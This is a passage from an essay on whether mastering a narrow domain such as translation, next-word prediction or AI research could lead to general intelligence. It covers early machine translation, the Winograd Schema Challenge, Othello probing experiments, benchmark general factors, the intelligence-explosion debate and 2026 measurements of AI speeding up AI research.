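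Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, said that machines might translate important kinds of text in several languages within "five, perhaps three, years". In the New York Times article *Russian Is Turned into English by a Fast Electronic Translator*, Plumb wrote that the number of words the device could store had no foreseeable limit.

But the sentences lacked most of what makes translation difficult. They included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses, and no word had more than two possible translations. The rules depended only on neighbouring words, and the team had written some dictionary entries specifically for the demonstration. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the program for a few months and then abandoned its approach.

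ALPAC (1966), a committee that reviewed the field for the US government, found that machines still could not translate general scientific text without human correction. It printed a recent translation from a system closely related to Georgetown's, in which guinea pigs had become "maritime piglets". Georgetown's 1954 sentences read better than this, and the committee described such early results as "deceptively encouraging". The US Air Force was paying $36 per thousand words for corrected machine translations, when it could have hired outside translators for $33.

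Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison with 1954 unfair because the 1954 program only had to handle sentences its designers had chosen. He agrees that the translation quality was poor and did not seem to justify the money. The ALPAC report ended most American funding for about twenty years. John Pierce, who chaired the committee, warned that experiments with miniature models of language had been seriously deceptive. That is also a fair judgement of the toy worlds AI researchers were building at the time.

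Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. In a 1964 paper he had written that the work had reached a "semantic barrier", and that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who also named the first-step fallacy, had made the same point in 1960 with a short story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. To translate "pen" correctly, a translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to resolve every such case, and that supplying one was out of the question.

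### AI-complete problems

If adequate translation requires understanding, and understanding requires knowledge of everything, then a machine that translates well must already be generally intelligent. In the 1980s researchers began to call such tasks "AI-complete", by analogy with the NP-complete problems in computing theory. Theorists have proved that they can convert every problem in a whole class into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has a comparable proof for translation, so the claim that it is AI-complete remains a suspicion.

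Translation turned out not to require general intelligence, at least by practical standards. In 2016 Google Translate began using neural networks that had learned only from sentences paired with their translations. The networks produced useful translations for millions of people but could do nothing else. No human translator handles jokes, contracts and poems perfectly either, though someone could still insist that mastering translation requires it.

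Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern tried to isolate the part of language that needs common sense. Their Winograd Schema Challenge (2012), named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Because the two sentences are so similar, the designers expected word statistics to be of little help.

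In a 2016 contest, the best program resolved 58% of the pronouns correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. By 2019, language models were getting about 90% right, close to the human level. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected the models were using clues the test's designers had missed. They wrote 44,000 new problems, called the collection WinoGrande, and used a program to remove those that could be solved by word association alone. The best model then scored 79%, while people scored 94%.

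Later models closed much of that gap too. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that they had acquired reliable common sense. These positions are compatible because the sentence pairs only sampled common sense. Their designers had assumed that no machine could do well on the sample without having the rest, but WinoGrande showed that part of the success had come from something other than common sense.

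### The next-word argument

The modern case for language starts from prediction and does not depend on any test. Ilya Sutskever, who was then still at OpenAI, put it most clearly in interviews in 2023. The argument has three steps:

1. People have written about nearly everything they think about, so a large collection of text contains evidence about almost every subject.
2. Text is the product of people, their thoughts and the events they describe, so a program can predict it very well only by modelling those things.
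3. A large enough network with enough text will therefore acquire general ability just by learning to predict.

Sutskever's example was a detective novel. On the last page the detective says "The murderer is", and the next word is a name. To predict that name, a program has to follow the plot, weigh the clues and understand the characters' motives. Hutter had reasoned the same way when he offered a prize for compressing Wikipedia, but he had no network that could make much use of the idea.

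### Knowledge outside text

Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun disputed the first step in *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022). They argued that language conveys knowledge in a compressed and very incomplete form, which works because speakers already share much experience. A recipe can omit how to hold a knife because its readers have hands and have seen people use knives. Browning and LeCun concluded that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence.

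They are right about skills such as riding a bicycle, because no book gives the force each muscle should apply at each moment. Their argument is weaker for knowledge that leaves indirect traces in writing. Nobody writes down a complete map of the world, but people often mention that one town is an hour north of another. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark estimated the latitude and longitude of cities from the internal values of Llama 2, a language model trained only on text.

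Text also records some of what people perceive. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT models how similar various colours were, identifying each colour by a code. From GPT-4's answers they reconstructed the colour wheel, with orange between red and yellow. People who are blind from birth also learn many such facts from conversation. Text therefore contains more about the physical world than Browning and LeCun's argument suggests, though knowing that orange lies between red and yellow doesn't teach anyone how firmly to grip a ripe tomato when picking it.

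### The octopus and the Othello board

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller challenged the second step in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders.

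The octopus handles small talk well, and it can reply with praise when the remaining islander describes a catapult she has made from coconuts. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with two sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to convey.

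Their argument combines a prediction about behaviour with a thesis about meaning. The prediction has failed. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, which replied with nonsense, and they reported that it could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals" either. Within a few years, larger models trained in much the same way could handle both. The octopus had heard only two people chatting, whereas a language model has seen text from many writers, including descriptions of bear attacks.

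Bender and Koller's thesis about meaning is harder to refute. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts, which text reveals. They say people understand "postage stamp" mostly through its links to letters, payment and post offices. If Bender and Koller's definition of meaning excludes these relations no matter how well a machine performs, their thesis has no consequences for AGI, because AGI depends on the tasks a machine can do.

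A related objection is that language models imitate understanding by repeating familiar patterns. The historian in Communications of the ACM tested this by giving ChatGPT the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of three doors to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch to the other closed door. ChatGPT explained very well why the contestant should switch. The historian then wrote six variants in which switching would not help. In one, the open door reveals the car, but ChatGPT still advised switching to another door and calculated a two-thirds chance that the car was behind it.

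This is good evidence that the program was relying on the famous version of the puzzle. But learning to predict can also produce something better than such tricks, as a simpler experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) showed. They trained a small Transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no board or rules. After training, it almost always predicted a legal next move.

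The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to work out from the model's internal values whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong on about 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter for an untrained model. Probes can detect information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal values to represent a slightly different position. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Learning to predict the text of a game had led this network to model the board.

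In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan and found a less complete internal model. One network, trained on the shortest routes, gave valid directions almost every time. But the street map implied by its answers contained roads that don't exist, some crossing over others. When the researchers forced it to take a detour at about 1% of the turns, only about two thirds of its routes were still valid. A network trained on random routes handled detours much better, so the quality of the internal model depended partly on the variety of the training text.

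Simple arithmetic helps explain these mixed results. Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on solving a difficult problem, and a model that can solve it saves ten bits on that word. The average saving is a thousandth of a bit per word, out of perhaps five bits in total. Grammar and common phrases offer much larger savings, so models tend to learn them first. Perfect prediction would require a model of whatever produced the text, as Sutskever says, but a network may predict almost as well by learning simple patterns, and the abilities people value most may barely affect its score.

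### From prediction to general ability

Even a perfect predictor of human text might be no better than the people who wrote it. If most writers make a certain mistake, the best prediction includes the mistake. Sutskever answered in 2023 that one could ask such a system what an exceptionally wise and capable person would say, and it might infer this from what it had learned about ordinary people.

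Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea with chess in 2024. They trained a Transformer on games by beginners and casual players, rated up to 1,000. When the model always played the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it performed at a level of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than a typical player's choice, but choosing it can't supply an idea that none of the players had. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them.

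The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which a solver has to find a new rule from a few examples, were a harder test of the third step. François Chollet, who designed them, noted in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% four years later, despite an enormous increase in the scale of training. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering, and had included many of the benchmark's public puzzles in its training.

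This is the clearest evidence that scaling up text prediction was not enough by itself. Sutskever had also become more doubtful. In a lecture that month, he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet and developers had nearly used it up.

Sceptics did not foresee how much developers could build on these models either. In 2021, Mitchell gave calling GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence" as an example of the first-step fallacy. She was right that GPT-3's performance did not prove what later work would achieve, but that work has produced far more general systems.

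### Breadth and gaps in late 2026

Current systems do well in fields that share little except that people can describe them in words. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The best score had been about 5% in July 2025. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money.

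ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain by familiarity. Each of its environments is a small game without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported these results for hidden environments in 2026:

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
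| GPT-6 Astra, standard test software | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, adapter with OpenAI's tools for managing context | September | 99.9% |

The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing systems, because the standard software is the same for every developer. Both results come from the same network, so the 37-point gap, between failing often and hardly failing at all, came from the software that managed its earlier observations and reasoning. The lower score was therefore not the limit of what the network could work out. But success at small games with clear goals is still weak evidence of ability at jobs in which the goal is unclear.

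Robots are much further behind. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a test proposed by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. They take the test as a sign that language alone is not enough for intelligence. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots had to complete 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks.

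Learning from text and images carries over to robots to some extent. In 2023 Google DeepMind adapted a model trained on web text and images to control a robot arm. The resulting model, RT-2, succeeded 62% of the time in new situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model trained mainly on robot data. RT-2 was also hundreds of times larger than the earlier model, so not all of the improvement came from language. A robot that can choose a suitable drink for a tired person may also still lack the physical skill to open the can.

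Language models are also uneven at learning after training. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. But it could translate only while those materials were in its input, because reading them did not change its weights. When Hendrycks and colleagues rated GPT-5 against a well-educated adult in 2025, they gave it 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories.

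Developers now let AI systems keep notes and retrieve old conversations, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much such aids can matter. After a year in an office, an employee has learned whom to ask and which rules people ignore, usually without writing any of it down. Notes may be a good enough substitute for this kind of learning, but nobody has yet shown this for a whole job.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

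Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on mental tests. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. All the abilities were positively correlated, and one general factor accounted for much of the variation. The same year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one dimension explained about 80% of the differences in public models' scores on a group of standard benchmarks.

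Language models' scores on separate abilities can rise together, as people's test scores can, because larger models learn more of everything. Correlated scores therefore don't establish that models have one underlying ability, which would support the transfer claim. Suppose that two abilities are completely separate, and that a model's score on each is the sum of its scale and an independent random amount. If the variance of scale is nine times that of the random amount, the correlation between the two scores is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models of nearly equal size, where the variance of scale is only a ninth of that of the random amount, the correlation falls to 0.1. Studies that compare very small models with very large ones will therefore find a strong general factor whether or not the abilities share a mechanism.

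The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. A test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything, so researchers usually leave it out, and they soon drop tests that every model passes. Most of the remaining tests are short text questions with answers that a program can check. If half of them measured making coffee, remembering a colleague's advice from months earlier and calming an angry customer in person, the general factor would probably be weaker.

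Even within the usual range, general capability doesn't fully explain benchmark scores. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a general dimension and a smaller one that separated Anthropic's Claude models from other models. The Claude models were relatively good at carrying out long tasks with tools, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Developers can evidently train some abilities more than others, as one would expect if the abilities were partly separate.

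### A narrow domain and a short route

A child who hears and reads a great deal may encounter 100 million words by the early teens. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. Tokens are shorter than words on average, so Qwen3's training text contained perhaps 270,000 words for each word the child encounters. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 200,000 years to read it all.

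LeCun objects to such comparisons because children also learn by looking. He estimates that the optic nerves of a four-year-old have carried about 10^14 bytes of data. At four bytes per token, Qwen3's training text comes to about 1.4 × 10^14 bytes, roughly the same amount. But children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason well, so the amount of visual data can't be the main reason that people need so little text. The comparison shows that developers have used an extremely large number of examples, but not how many a better learner might need.

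A model needs little of that text to learn language itself. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), by Yian Zhang and colleagues, compared models trained on between one million and one billion words with one trained on about 30 billion. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters, learned most of the grammatical features tested. Models needed far more text to acquire common-sense knowledge and the skills for practical tasks. The form of language is therefore a fairly narrow domain that a network can learn from relatively little text, and most of the remaining text supplies knowledge of other things.

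Models seem to learn much of that knowledge one fact at a time. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion adjustable values, rose from 25% with about ten such documents to more than 55% with about 10,000. When they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents, it did worse on those questions. Neither a model nor a person can deduce a minor painter's birthplace from general intelligence.

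Language is therefore a shortcut mainly for the builders. They could use one training objective instead of writing down common sense, as Lenat's staff did for Cyc, or designing separate programs for geography and law. The network still had to learn a vast number of separate facts and patterns from text that people had spent centuries writing.

The builders also had to add more than text, and one early addition was human feedback. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write good answers to users' requests and to rank a model's answers, then trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. In 2022 they reported that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion adjustable values to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The feedback was almost entirely in English, yet the models also became better at following instructions in other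 languages. This is real transfer, although pretraining had already taught the models those languages, as in the later experiments with mathematics.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came next. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 such problems in one stage of training Qwen3, and the largest model's score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 70% to 85%. Training on images added abilities that text could not, such as reading a chart, but seems to have done little for reasoning in words. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored the same on the bar exam with and without this training. Tools let a model search for a fact or run a program instead of relying on its memory, and coding agents depend on them entirely. xAI reported in 2025 that Grok 4 scored 25% without tools and 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions.

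All of these additions built on a network that had already learned from a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a system sometimes gets right. A network with random values would practically never write a correct solution to a competition problem, so it would have nothing to learn from. A network that already predicts text well writes one often enough to start improving.

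## Programming and AI research as a route

People supplied most of what language models still lacked after pretraining, including human feedback, problems with checkable answers, and tools. The strongest bootstrap claim is that a machine could take over this work even if it were good only at designing machines. Mastering the small domain of programming and AI research would then lead to mastering all the others.

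### From Good's explosion to seed AI

I. J. Good developed his 1959 idea of an "explosion" in a 1965 article. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser reports that Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

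Good's 1965 machine already surpasses people at everything, so his argument does not show how a narrow machine could become general. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an answer, a "seed AI", which is a program built to understand, change and improve itself. It could start well below human level as long as it was good enough at improving its own design. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Yudkowsky with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". Two of them warn in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, that people now use the term for very different things, with some meaning any feedback from AI to AI research and others only a process that runs without people.

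Yudkowsky thought that a seed AI would differ from all earlier technology because it would rewrite itself, improving its own ability to make further improvements. People had improved their tools for thousands of years, but their brains had stayed much the same.

### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky defended a scenario later called "foom", in which one project's AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months. He reasoned that a process whose results speed up its own progress should either stall or accelerate sharply. Steady, moderate growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

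Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims that its tools improve one another so quickly that it will soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Real toolmakers also use their own tools, but they depend on thousands of other firms for parts, power, ideas and customers, and those firms also benefit from each improvement. Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his inventions to make the laboratory better at inventing, a strategy he called bootstrapping. The inventions changed computing everywhere, but the laboratory never got far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because they left the engineers' brains unchanged.

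In another 2008 article, Hanson suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might one day double in a week to a month once machines could replace human workers. But he expected many firms and machines to contribute to that growth and share in it. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that foom had some chance of happening, but that many people still overestimated that chance. Byrnes, who expects a sudden leap once someone finds the core of intelligence, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the leap doesn't require self-improvement.

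### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

The bootstrap claim depends on three premises:

- Narrow skills are enough to automate AI research.
- Each gain makes the next one easier by a sufficient amount.
- Computing power, experiments and data do not become the limit.

A simple model shows how large a sufficient amount is. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that doubling A halves the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that A grows at the rate

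dA/dt = k × A^E,

where k is a constant and E is an elasticity. A 1% increase in A makes improvements arrive about E% faster. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the model gives these results:

| E | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
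| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3 years and 4 months |

In the first row the loop fades, although A never stops growing. In the last row it accelerates so fast that every later doubling would happen within the first 41 months. No real quantity can grow without limit in a finite time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) traces the discussion of such growth in AI back to a 1985 paper by Solomonoff, and points out that in nature limited resources usually turn it into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows where the curve would flatten for AI research, and it could be well above AGI or well below it.

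Cunningham and colleagues divide E into two parts. One is the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones, which can become easier or harder as ideas accumulate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found this part to be well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The other part is AI's contribution to finding better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. If existing ideas contribute 0.5, AI has to contribute more than 0.5 for the loop to accelerate. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, because progress could slow down even if machines did all AI research.

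### Experiments, computers and data

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half, and making that process even cheaper saves almost nothing more. A real example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. In 2025 it made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this was a small case of AI improving itself, but it shortened Gemini's training time by only 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to produce growth spurts that stall until AI can also speed up the slow parts.

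Researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even researchers who thought infinitely fast could finish it only twice as fast. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, but an attempt to estimate how far skilled labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

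Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, which suggests another limit. An automated researcher might invent excellent algorithms that are useful only on computers nobody has built yet. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their own computers were growing. If their computers had stayed the same, they might have found different algorithms.

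Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible obstacles to this route. AlphaZero could improve by playing itself because the rules of the game always determined who had won. A machine that builds an AI doctor needs a way to test whether the doctor's advice is good, and running the program faster does not make patients recover sooner. The machine may therefore be able to write the learning program for a new domain but have to collect the evidence no faster than people do.

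Extra income can relieve some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. That speed is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected, but the feedback loop passes through many industries, as Hanson argued. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an explosion, because adding agents and compute to a problem produces more repetition and waste.

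### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do by itself. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of which involve software, and gives the same tasks to a model. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's estimated chance of success is 50%.

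METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human 12 hours, not that it can work reliably for that long. When METR first tested GPT-5, its 50% horizon was more than two hours, but its horizon for 80% success was less than half an hour. The tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much of a researcher's work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its collection contains too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which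 lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up again later in 2026.

Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models such as o3. Human researchers could produce such an acceleration with one good idea, and it would not necessarily continue.

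### The companies' own figures

The companies publish more direct measures of AI's part in their research. Every figure in this table is self-reported:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of code added to Anthropic's software that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025 |
| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
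| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that its internal coding AI uses | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier |
| Anthropic employees' productivity with its best internal model | About 12 times as high as without AI, in October 2026 |

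Most of the Anthropic figures come from the company's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the 26% figure in September. That figure covers work that people still supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The productivity figure comes from informal polls of employees, as The Indian Express explains in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

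These figures measure AI's share of the work, which is large and growing, but not how much faster research is going. An engineer who adds eight times as much code may be adding code that nobody would have thought worth writing before. METR (2026) tried to allow for this in a survey of technical workers by asking separately about the speed and the value of their work. The workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

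People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster, so surveys probably exaggerate the benefit. The tools have improved greatly since then. When METR tried a similar experiment later, developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, since they might have had to do them without it. METR (2026) therefore considers its newer estimate of the speedup a likely lower bound.

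### Anthropic's pace in 2026

Anthropic's estimates of its overall speed-up were lower than its employees' estimates of their own productivity gains. In August 2026 it reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version of the report and allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. In September it still found no sustained doubling of its pace and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

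METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than Anthropic's figure, partly because METR included newer models that the company had not released. METR's researchers, who spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

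This is the best independent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison, and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

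Outsiders have little other evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with the best earlier sustained rate, and the company told investors that it might be about to reach that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already reached it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

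Even a real doubling of pace does not show that the loop sustains itself. A company whose AI doubles its speed once will do ten years' work in five, and then continue at that speed. For the loop to accelerate, each new model has to increase the speed again. Cunningham and colleagues also call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue with the same compute and staff, and Anthropic's computing power continued to grow. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

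### How strong the loop is

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research had both been roughly tripling every year, so they assumed that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. Results from past models suggested that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score, or 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

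To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no advantage at the time of the earlier model. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, so the true value was probably even further below the threshold.

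The authors stress that the effect seems to be growing, and newer figures fit that. In October 2026 Anthropic's employees reported twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this would meet the 15% condition if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But METR regards the employees' answers as very weak evidence, and writing programs twice as fast doesn't make the whole company's research twice as fast. The loop may be approaching the threshold, but nobody has shown that it has crossed it.

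### Open-ended research

AI research involves choosing a worthwhile question and recognising a convincing answer, as well as engineering. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do all of this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

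Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and scientists who have already answered a question may be hard to convince of a different answer. But the pattern agrees with METR's finding that Anthropic's models still worked mainly as assistants. It also agrees with an earlier experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, who asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from people or from a language model. Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher before the researchers tried them, but afterward the scores for those ideas fell much further than the scores for the human ideas. That experiment used a model from 2024, and newer models may choose better ideas.

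Automated research could still succeed without much judgement if each idea took little time and computing power to test, because a company could try thousands and keep those that worked. This approach suits problems with a quick, reliable score, such as making a program run faster. It is much less suitable when each test requires a large training run or when researchers disagree about what counts as success.

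### Whether coding agents are narrow

The strongest form of the bootstrap claim starts from a machine that can design machines and do little else. Such programs have existed for a long time. Lenat's Eurisko stalled without his help. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google presented AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, which is impressive for a program with so little built in. But people had to supply the tasks and the scoring, and it didn't build anything more general.

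The systems that now speed up AI research began as general language models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can follow a vague request, read a scientific paper and explain its results because the model behind it learned from text about nearly everything. People also use it widely outside computing. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports that computer scientists accounted for only about a third of the 78,000 research sessions with Claude Code that Anthropic examined from August and September 2026. Almost half of the sessions involved analysing data, and only about 2% involved developing research ideas or hypotheses.

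These agents are therefore poor evidence that a narrow skill can grow into general intelligence, because they already have much of the breadth that the bootstrap is supposed to supply. Further training on programs probably improves some related skills, as the experiments on code and mathematics suggested, but nobody has built an equally good AI researcher that knows only programming. If AI research requires broad knowledge, a system must acquire most of that knowledge before the loop can start.

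The remaining claim is that broad but uneven systems could build the abilities they still lack. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at programming, mathematics and other work with checkable results while practical abilities lag behind. The loop could continue this way because it requires only the skills that improve algorithms. But a system working only to raise its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep updating its weights while in use. Either discovery could help it acquire many of the missing abilities at once.

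## How predictions about AI have fared, and why

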